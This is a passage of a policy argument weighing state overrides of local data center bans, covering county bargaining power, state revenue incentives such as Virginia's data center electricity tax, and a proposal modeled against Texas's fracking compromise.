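The November results weaken the democratic argument for a state override, because people who never attend hearings could vote, and opponents still won easily. The argument about siting is stronger, but it assumes that a state would consider the neighbors when choosing sites. A state that collects most of the revenue while the neighbors live with the noise has a reason to approve too many data centers. Virginia's electricity tax on data centers, for example, goes to the state's general fund. An override would also take away a county's main bargaining tool.

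Texas's compromise on fracking has a similar weakness. A city may limit noise, but a company can challenge the limit as commercially unreasonable, so the neighbors' protection depends partly on what it costs the company. A state that wants to override data center bans should first set its own limits on noise, exhaust and water use, based on what people nearby can tolerate. It could then overrule a town's ban only for projects that meet those limits.
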